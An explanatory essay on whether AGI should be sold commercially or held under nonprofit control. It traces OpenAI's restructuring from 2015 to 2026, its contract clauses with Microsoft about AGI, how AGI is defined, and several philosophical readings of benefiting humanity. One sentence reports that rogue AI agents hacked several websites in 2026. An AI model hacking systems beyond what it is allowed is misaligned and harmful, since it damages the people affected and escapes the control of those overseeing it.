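# Commercialising AGI or holding it under nonprofit control for the benefit of humanity

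## The two positions and how OpenAI brought them into conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do most of the work people now do for pay. Several companies are trying to build one. Some of them have promised that it will benefit all of humanity, and they pay for the research by selling products and shares. People have argued for years about whether that promise is compatible with raising money this way. They disagree about whether an organisation that builds AGI may sell it as a product, or whether a body with no owners should hold it for everyone.

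Supporters of commercialising AGI usually start with the cost of building it. Computers and staff for the largest models cost many billions of dollars, far more than donors have ever given one laboratory, but investors will provide that much if they expect a return. Selling the technology also gets it to many people quickly, and paying customers find out what it is good for. On this view, a nonprofit that cannot afford to build AGI would have nothing to control, and somebody with fewer scruples would build it instead.

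Supporters of nonprofit control argue that AGI would be a substitute for human labour. Most people live by selling their labour, so the owner of AGI could collect much of what employers now pay in wages, and would hold a kind of power that no company has had. Supporters also argue that whoever controls AGI must be free to give up revenue by delaying a release or stopping altogether. Directors who answer to shareholders always have a reason not to do this, and most of the people who would bear the consequences have no vote. Supporters therefore favour a nonprofit, which has no owners to enrich.

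The two camps can overlap more than this suggests, because who gets the profit and who makes the decisions are separate questions. A nonprofit may charge for what it does, as many hospitals and universities do. It may also control a company that has outside investors, which is roughly the arrangement OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has today.

Some people would accept a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which a company keeps its investors but takes on a legal duty to the public. Others propose public ownership, in which a government holds the technology, or shares in it, for its citizens, or an international project that states would pay for and govern together, much as European governments run the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Supporters of public control can object to both companies and nonprofits on the grounds that the public did not elect their boards.

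### The terms of the dispute

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, a short public statement of its principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on how well a system performs at work, regardless of whether it thinks as people do.

A nonprofit is an organisation with no owners. It may earn more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who run it. If it is a charity, the law also ties its assets to a public purpose.

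A share is a slice of a company's ownership. It normally gives its holder a claim on part of the profits and a vote. A holder's voting power is their portion of all the votes, used mainly to elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Money and votes usually go together, but a company can legally separate them. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one share with no financial value whose only use is to let an outside trust elect directors. Much of OpenAI's present structure depends on the same kind of separation.

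A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and seeks profit like any other company, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit that the company names for itself. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by Ortutay, illustrates what this could change with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so by Gadinis's account the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern. Few PBCs have traded on a stock exchange, and until late 2026 those that did were fairly small, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

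An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Afterwards, anyone can trade the shares on an exchange, and the company has to publish its finances. Anthropic held the largest IPO in history on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). By the end of the day, investors valued the company at $1.75 trillion (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

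### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI is the main case because it has held both positions. It began as a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and over eleven years it moved in stages towards a stock market listing without fully giving up the nonprofit.

Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced OpenAI as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015, in a press release reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The founders wanted to develop digital intelligence in whatever way would do people everywhere the most good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They argued that researchers with no financial obligations could concentrate on how their work affected people. They also wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed as safety allowed. Their backers, including Musk, pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received a little over $130 million in donations.

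In **April 2018**, OpenAI published its Charter, which set out a mission specifically about AGI: to ensure that it "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this outcome. Read literally, the mission did not require OpenAI to build AGI first, or to own anything if someone else did. OpenAI also undertook to help other organisations with safety, rather than race them, once AGI was close. The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), described OpenAI as fully committed to AGI and noted that Musk had recently distanced himself from the organisation.

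In March 2019, less than a year later, the founders decided that donations would not be enough and set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form let it raise such sums while still serving the mission. It therefore made OpenAI LP a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn up to a fixed limit and anything above that went to the nonprofit. In *The OpenAI Mission*, posted the same day, Brockman and Sutskever presented the company as a way both to raise capital for building safe AGI and to distribute AGI's benefits.

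Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the company's structure as a safeguard, describing both the cap on shareholders' returns and the promise not to race as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. That November, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

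On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and run the business itself. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares for what it gave up, and would spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. As in 2019, OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined. The sums were now larger, and it said investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares.

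On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. At the time, Musk was suing to stop the conversion. OpenAI still planned to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and replace its capped shares with ordinary ones.

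OpenAI completed the change, known as the recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. Although the Foundation holds a minority of the shares, it has a special right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Nonprofit control of OpenAI now rests on that right and does not depend on the Foundation's share of the profits.

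Through 2026 OpenAI continued to speak of common benefit while leaving itself room to change its principles. *Our principles*, from April 2026, includes adaptability as a heading. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had become a much larger force in the world than a few years earlier, said it expected to revise its positions as it learned more, and promised to be open about when and why its operating principles changed. OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit*, also from 2026, that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, not only the companies that build the most capable systems.

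On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that must review a company's documents before it can sell shares to the public. It had not decided on timing. The company told reporters it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak, as the Associated Press reported in *We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it* (2026).

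OpenAI has not gone public since then. In an interview on 11 September, Altman ruled out doing so in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Rogue AI agents had hacked several websites in the preceding months, and a researcher at Anthropic had resigned that week, accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman also defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure". He said the company had put up with it for so long because it needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". This is close to the argument for nonprofit control, which OpenAI had proposed to end less than two years earlier.

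It is hard to tell from outside whether safety was the whole reason for the delay. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that the markets were not to blame. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Ma notes that it was already leaning towards a delay in June, when shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had jumped after its IPO and then tumbled. OpenAI has also had some trouble raising money privately. In September it was looking for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion of this, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly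 raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. EconoTimes reported that the round was still open on 1 December and that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI has not named a date.

Two of OpenAI's rivals make a similar promise under different legal forms. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded, is a PBC whose shares now trade on the Nasdaq. A trust with no financial stake in the company chooses some of its directors. Ortutay reports that Anthropic pledges in its regulatory filings to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity through responsible development of advanced AI. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, part of the ordinary listed company Alphabet, and has no nonprofit above it. Its stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

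## What it means to commercialise AGI, and who says when it exists

People who argue about commercialising AGI often mean different transactions. A developer can make money from a model in at least four ways, and someone can accept one and oppose another without contradiction.

The most familiar way to commercialise an AI model is to sell use of it. A customer sends a request to the developer's computers and gets an answer, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The developer keeps the model, so it can still refuse a customer or switch the model off.

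Licensing gives the other firm more, including the right to build on the technology and often a copy of it. OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Musk complained in public that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a text message in which Altman replied that Microsoft had a copy for its own products but OpenAI could still offer access to the model. A developer can't easily withdraw a copy once another company is running it, so licensing is the bigger step if the technology might turn out to be dangerous.

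Selling shares in future profits transfers no technology, but investors still hold their claim when AGI arrives. In draft terms from August 2018, OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, read the document and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

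A developer can also keep the model to itself and use it to make money, for example by trading on financial markets or designing drugs. Nobody outside the company buys any AI, so a rule against selling or licensing AGI would not apply. If AGI outperforms people at most work, this could be the most lucrative option, and also the hardest for outsiders to see.

OpenAI's founders combined these in different ways. In November 2015 Musk proposed a nonprofit that would eventually earn more than it spent and add the surplus to its reserves, which allows sales but rules out shares in the profits. In July 2019 OpenAI preferred licensing to selling products. It said building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Even so, it began selling access to its models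 in 2020.

Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk said he had not objected to a for-profit arm, as long as "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". He said its profits would be limited and it would cease to exist once someone had figured out AGI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also depended on the arrival of AGI, but it did not require the for-profit arm to close.

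### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI said it needed capital, and when Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies" but not AGI. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that OpenAI said on its website that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (IP, or intellectual property, means the rights to the models and the methods behind them). OpenAI also wrote that Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

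The clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. But the published wording only kept AGI from Microsoft, and did not stop OpenAI from selling it or using it internally for profit. Whether AGI benefited everyone would depend on what the nonprofit's board did with it.

The board also decided when AGI existed. The 2019 contract, which became public during Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI almost in the Charter's words, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026)). In November 2023 the board had six members, and three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, ran the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual to let a board decide this,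 but that he saw no legal obstacle. He expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with that mission.

Under these terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because a declaration would take its best technology away from Microsoft, while Microsoft stood to gain if AGI was never declared. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computers. Altman said in 2023 that he hoped Microsoft would keep investing because there was "a long way to go" before AGI, and a declaration would have put that investment at risk. The clause was probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations than it would have been if OpenAI had invoked it.

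A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly changed the test. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is easier to quantify than "most economically valuable work", but it measures potential profit rather than the range of work a system can do. A very popular product that could do only a few jobs might pass, and a system that could do nearly every job might fail if competition kept its price close to its cost.

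The profit test made OpenAI wait to reserve AGI for humanity until it had a system capable of paying its early investors in full. Microsoft would still have preferred a late declaration, but it had less to lose from an early one. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up at the trial, the company's president, Brad Smith, had projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion of investment, GeekWire reported. OpenAI still had a reason to claim AGI early, but it would have had to show how much money its systems could make. Holding a powerful model back for safety would have made that harder. The test still left room for judgement, because it reportedly required the *ability* to generate the profits, and the companies could have argued over a forecast.

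By 2025 each company's view of the technology matched its interest in the contract, though both may have been sincere. OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to a report summarised by OODA Loop. Microsoft reportedly withheld its approval of OpenAI's restructuring to get the clause removed, The Decoder wrote.

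The two companies settled on new terms on 28 October 2025, the day of the recapitalisation. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI (2025) did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts. The terms treated different rights differently:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
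- Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. These included models that OpenAI intended only for research or for use inside the company.
- Its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API on its cloud service Azure, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

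OpenAI gave up its original exclusion of AGI from commercial terms here. Microsoft could now license AGI, and AGI mattered mainly because its arrival would end certain payments and privileges. The only things OpenAI still held back were in its research and internal models, and holding them back benefited OpenAI itself. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer contains the exclusion.

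The October terms made an early declaration very valuable to OpenAI. The revenue share was about 20%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, so verified AGI would have saved OpenAI roughly $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales, and cost Microsoft the same amount, just as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The panel prevented OpenAI from securing these savings by its own declaration alone, but it could rule only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had chosen not to declare it, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators, Microsoft would have had no reason to object.

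In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI (2026)). On 27 April they amended the agreement again. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before, but only through 2030 and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI (2026)). Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

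Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is clearly right for the revenue share and exclusivity. It is less certain for research, because the April announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the research rights, and the October rule may still govern them. If it does, OpenAI would still gain a little from declaring AGI before 2030. Otherwise, neither company now has a contractual reason to claim or deny that AGI has arrived.

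In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it later. GeekWire found that OpenAI could force the later payment by going public or by reaching a milestone that the companies redacted in their public filings. The Information reported that AGI might be one of the conditions. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was something else, but the remark doesn't rule out AGI, because a deal that pays out at AGI doesn't stop there. If AGI was the milestone, OpenAI stood to collect $35 billion for reaching it. Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July without explaining why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It was free to buy the shares at any time, so the payment is not evidence that anyone had declared AGI.

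### Would a 2026 system count as AGI?

Suppose the expert panel had to decide whether a system like the strongest ones of late 2026 counts as AGI. The system proves famous theorems and finishes software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day, but it still fails at some things most people find easy. The panel's decision would depend on how it interpreted almost every word of the Charter's definition.

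The failures at easy tasks do not settle the question, because the system only has to outperform humans at *most* work. (Reuters paraphrases the test as outperforming "most humans", but in the Charter "most" describes the work.) How much work that covers depends on whether it is counted by tasks or by jobs. If a system does nine of the ten steps in an office job better than the employee but cannot do the tenth, it outperforms a person at 90% of the tasks but has not taken over the job, because the employer still needs somebody for the tenth step. The result also depends on whether the panel includes physical work. If it does, a large part of the economy is out of reach for a system without a capable robot, which can't lift a patient or mend a roof.

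Even complete mastery of theorem-proving would add little to a system's share of *economically valuable* work, because employers pay very few people to attempt famous conjectures. Software counts for much more, but work loses market value once a machine can do it cheaply. In 1800 most people worked on the land. Machines have since taken over most of that work in rich countries, and farming is now a small part of their economies. The same could happen to software if AI makes it cheap. A panel would then find the system closer to AGI if it valued work using wages from before the change rather than after it.

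To decide whether the system *outperforms* humans, the panel has to choose which humans to compare it with and what to measure. The system may beat a typical programmer but lose to the best one. It may cost far less than an accountant but occasionally make a mistake that no accountant would. Reuters notes that AI systems have passed average human scores on tests of visual reasoning, English and competition mathematics. It also asks whether anyone can measure how well a system does real work without deploying it, or when laws have slowed its use.

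A panel that counted desk tasks at current wages and compared the system with a typical employee on speed and cost might well call it AGI. If the same panel counted whole jobs, included physical work and demanded an expert's reliability, it would say no. Both rulings would fit the Charter's wording. The Charter also refers to "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might qualify together, whereas the 2019 contract required "a" system that could do it all.

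Such a panel might disagree about whether AGI exists, as the two chief executives did. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Nadella would wait for the world economy to grow by 10% before saying AGI exists, a test that depends on how fast others adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

### Whether a threshold is the right tool

Some of this trouble may come from looking for a single moment when AGI arrives. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, but now saw it as one step in a gradual series of increasingly useful systems, The Decoder reported. If capability and revenue both grow gradually, a small improvement can have enormous consequences under a contract that changes the companies' rights at a single point. Two models a month apart might be nearly identical, yet Microsoft would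 have had full rights to one and none to the other. This gives the companies a strong reason to dispute whether a model counts as AGI.

The reply is that contracts need a date, because a payment is either due or not and a company needs to know whether its licence is still valid. Law often draws sharp lines through gradual changes, as it does with the age of adulthood, and people accept the arbitrariness because they can check a birth certificate. Reuters makes a similar point about catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters. Vague terms led to a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane, and issuers have since moved towards triggers anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

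Wind speed works as a trigger because it is closely related to the damage the insurer cares about. A similar measure is hard to find for AGI. Profit is observable, but it also depends on prices and competition. A calendar date is the clearest trigger, but it is unrelated to what the technology can do. This hardly matters for the revenue share, since the companies can agree on an end date and a cap and both know roughly what they are getting. It matters more for control of the technology, because the original reason for withholding AGI from Microsoft was what AGI would be able to do. Under the April 2026 terms, Microsoft has its licence until the end of 2032, however capable OpenAI's models become before then.

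## What "the benefit of all humanity" could mean

OpenAI's original terms with Microsoft left AGI to the nonprofit and "the rest of humanity", but did not specify what the rest of humanity would get. OpenAI's mission does not specify this either. A company could claim to have benefited humanity by making people richer on average, by making the poorest people richer, or just by avoiding a disaster. These aims can require opposite decisions about what to build and whom to charge.

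### The companies' wordings

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the promises of three leading developers. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates the company, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Both statements describe the company's own work. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is a promise about the outcome, whoever builds AGI.

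OpenAI's is also the only one of the three with the word "all". A change can benefit humanity and still leave some people worse off, as the railways benefited Britain but ruined the coachmen. "All of humanity" more naturally means that everybody gets something, though it could be read just as loosely.

In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. (A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own, as a trustee does.) The promise about power is the most specific of these, though "unduly" allows some concentration, presumably including OpenAI's own.

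The wording in OpenAI's tax returns has changed much more. American nonprofits describe their mission every year on a public return called Form 990, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole", to help the world build safe AI, to see the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the openness in 2018 and the words "as a whole" in 2020. In 2021 its goal became to develop safe AI itself rather than help the world build it. In 2022 it added the word "safely", so that its AI would be the kind that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return it cut everything except one sentence, which is its current mission.

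Press coverage focused on the loss of "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word had been in every earlier return. In the texts Gioino reprints, it appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mention safe AI. The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and the aim of wide and even distribution, which was the only part of the mission about how the benefits should be divided.

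OpenAI does not seem to have explained the cut directly. Gioino quotes a December 2024 passage in which OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". But that passage is about 2019, and OpenAI published it almost a year before the shortened return came out. The innocent explanation is that OpenAI was making its tax return match its Charter, which had used the short wording since 2018. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024), which Altman signed on 13 November 2024, still used the long wording, so OpenAI had been giving the public and the tax authority different statements of its mission for more than six years.

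Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and described it in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* He takes it as a signal that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. This is hard to infer from a tax form, since OpenAI kept its safety commitments in the Charter and repeats them elsewhere. He argues more convincingly, in a passage Gioino quotes, that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

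Anthropic has changed its wording too, but only once. In its 2021 certificate, the company promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but every later version up to 2024 refers to the long-term benefit of humanity instead (Willison, 2026).

### Five readings

Philosophers and economists have long argued about what makes a change good for a group of people, and most of their answers are consistent with the companies' phrase. The definitions below compare how well off each person would be under some policy with how well off they are now.

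On the **total gain** reading, you add up everybody's gains, subtract everybody's losses, and choose the policy with the largest result. This is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick. It doesn't matter who receives the gains, except that a given sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Anthropic comes close to this reading in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which lists among the company's values the aim to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run".

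The **no losers** reading requires that at least one person gains and nobody ends up worse off than now. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Robert Nozick used a similar test for property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he thought, roughly, that a person could claim an unowned thing as long as this left nobody else worse off. An owner of AGI could pass this test and keep nearly all the gains.

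**Equal shares** means everybody gains the same amount. If several policies achieve this, the best is the one that gives everyone the most. If none does, the best is the one with the smallest gap between the largest and smallest gains. Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality of resources is a well-known source for the idea. Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells, until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle.

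**Priority to the worst off** comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On this view, the best policy leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible, so inequality is acceptable when it makes that group better off. Derek Parfit later described a milder version, in which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, but large gains to better-off people can still outweigh gains to the worst off.

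The last reading is **no catastrophe or domination**. On this reading, a policy benefits humanity if it keeps the chance of an irreversible disaster below some very low limit and gives nobody unchecked power over everyone else. People can then decide how to divide the gains. The part about catastrophe comes from Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The part about domination comes from Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and nothing would stop him.

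### Three policies compared

Suppose the world consists of three equally large groups that start out equally well off, and someone must choose between three policies for AGI. Policy C might be to sell AGI to whoever pays most and ignore the people it puts out of work. Policy A might be a more careful version that compensates them just enough, and Policy B might be a system of common ownership that grows more slowly and pays everyone the same. The numbers are changes in wellbeing.

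| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 2 | 142 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 35 | 105 |
| C | 120 | 50 | −5 | 165 |

C has the greatest total gain but fails the no-losers test, because group 3 loses 5. A and B both pass. B is the only policy with equal shares, and it is also best for the worst-off group, which gets 35 under B, 2 under A and −5 under C.

Under Parfit's milder version, whether B comes first depends on how much extra weight the worst off get. Suppose a unit gained or lost by group 3 counts *k* times as much as a unit for anyone else. A then scores 140 + 2*k*, B scores 70 + 35*k* and C scores 170 − 5*k*. B is best only if *k* is greater than 2.5, so somebody who gives the worst off double weight would still choose C.

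The no-catastrophe reading gives no answer yet, because the table doesn't cover risk or power. B looks the fairest, but if one company pays out the 35 units and can stop whenever it likes, Pettit would count everyone else as dominated.

The groups could also redistribute their gains. If group 1 gave 7 of its 120 units to group 3 under C, the result would be (113, 50, 2), which is at least as good as A for everybody. If the groups pooled C's gains and divided them equally, each would get 55, which beats B. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement whenever the winners *could* compensate the losers in this way, even if they don't. If compensation were certain, much of the disagreement between the readings would disappear. Someone who wants to commercialise AGI can argue for making the total as large as possible and sharing it afterwards.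 But once group 1 has its 120 units and the influence that comes with them, the others may have no way to make it share.

Gains alone are also not enough information. If the groups had started at 10, 100 and 200, C would leave them at 130, 150 and 195, and B at 45, 135 and 235. C would then be best for the worst off and leave the groups closest together. Equal shares of the *gains* from AGI would preserve today's gap between, say, Norway and Burkina Faso.

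A and C might also carry a small risk of irreversible disaster that B does not. If the chance is 1% and each group loses 1,000 units in the disaster, C's expected total (the average of its possible totals, weighted by probability) is 0.99 × 165 − 0.01 × 3,000, or about 133. A's is about 111, and B's stays at 105, so someone who only wants the greatest total should still choose C despite the risk. But if each group loses 10,000 units, C's expected total falls to about −137 and B is clearly best.

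Under the other readings, a smaller disaster is enough to count against A. The no-losers test now excludes A as well as C, because everybody might lose under A. This holds even if people care only about their average result, since group 3 would accept a 1% risk of losing 1,000 units in exchange for a gain of 2, an expected loss of about 8. A 1% risk of an irreversible disaster would presumably also exceed any limit that a supporter of the no-catastrophe reading would set. Everyone except the utilitarian therefore prefers B, provided B does not put too much power in one place, and the utilitarian does too if the disaster is bad enough.

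People making real decisions do not have numbers like these, and the probability of disaster is the one they disagree about most. Somebody who thinks it is one in a million can ignore it in most of these calculations. A company that sells AGI has a reason to believe the probability is low, and people who distrust the company may be too quick to believe it is high.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not chosen a single reading. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", which is about a minimum for each person, and also promises to resist the consolidation of power. It admits that its aims can conflict and expects it may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. In *Built for broad benefit*, it says everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, which is less than an actual share.

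Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides success into five "pillars": the technical problems of AI safety are solved, safe practice is universal and backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, AI expands prosperity, and everyone shares the benefits. The safety pillars are close to the no-catastrophe reading. The prosperity pillar combines "unprecedented economic growth" with a good life for every person, and the last pillar is about distribution. The wording does not specify which pillar should take priority if, for example, faster growth meant more risk.

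### Who counts as humanity

The three groups in the worked example did not include future generations. Most of the people whom AGI could affect may not have been born yet, and including them changes the totals. If a disaster killed everyone, the loss would include all the lives that would otherwise have followed. A utilitarian who counts those lives in full will refuse even a tiny risk of extinction in exchange for a large gain today. The same person might also accept heavy losses to people now alive if these made the far future a little safer, which critics find alarming. The word "long-term" in Anthropic's purpose is compatible with both conclusions.

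The no-losers test hardly works for future people. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a large policy change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist. AGI would be a large enough change. Someone born in 2150 under policy C could not complain that C made them worse off than B would have, because under B they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Anyone who wants to protect future people therefore needs a different test, such as whether a policy leaves whoever lives then with a decent life.

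Geography raises more practical difficulties. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and about 96% of people live outside the United States. Those people can buy the products if they can afford them and their governments allow it, but they mostly pay taxes to other states and vote in other elections. A large American tax on AI profits could satisfy a reading of "all" that includes only people in the United States. Rawls meant his principle for a single society, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he declined to extend it to the whole world. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge have argued that he should have. OpenAI's goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" makes the global reading hard to avoid.

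Anthropic's pillars contain a tension of this kind. The company wants benefits to reach people everywhere, but it also wants democracies to "hold the lead in AI". People living under authoritarian governments are therefore meant to benefit while their countries stay behind. Anthropic could reply that a lead for dictatorships would be worse for those people too. That may well be true, but Anthropic would be making that judgement on their behalf.

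### Receiving goods or having a say

Someone might get cheap medicine, a monthly payment and an excellent AI assistant but have no influence over what the developer does next. Whether they have received the full benefit of AGI depends on whether that benefit includes a say in the developer's decisions.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only "for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also argued, with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, that everyone should get some of the gain because everyone would be exposed to the risk. The principle is mostly about distributing benefits. Bostrom thought a company could satisfy it while paying its shareholders normally up to some very high level of profit, perhaps a trillion dollars a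 year, with anything above that going to humanity. The principle also doesn't require asking people about their ideals, since ideals can be widely shared whether or not anyone asks.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. Even if developers found the one true moral theory, Gabriel argues, building it into their systems would impose it on everyone who disagreed. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for values that most traditions already share, such as human rights. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

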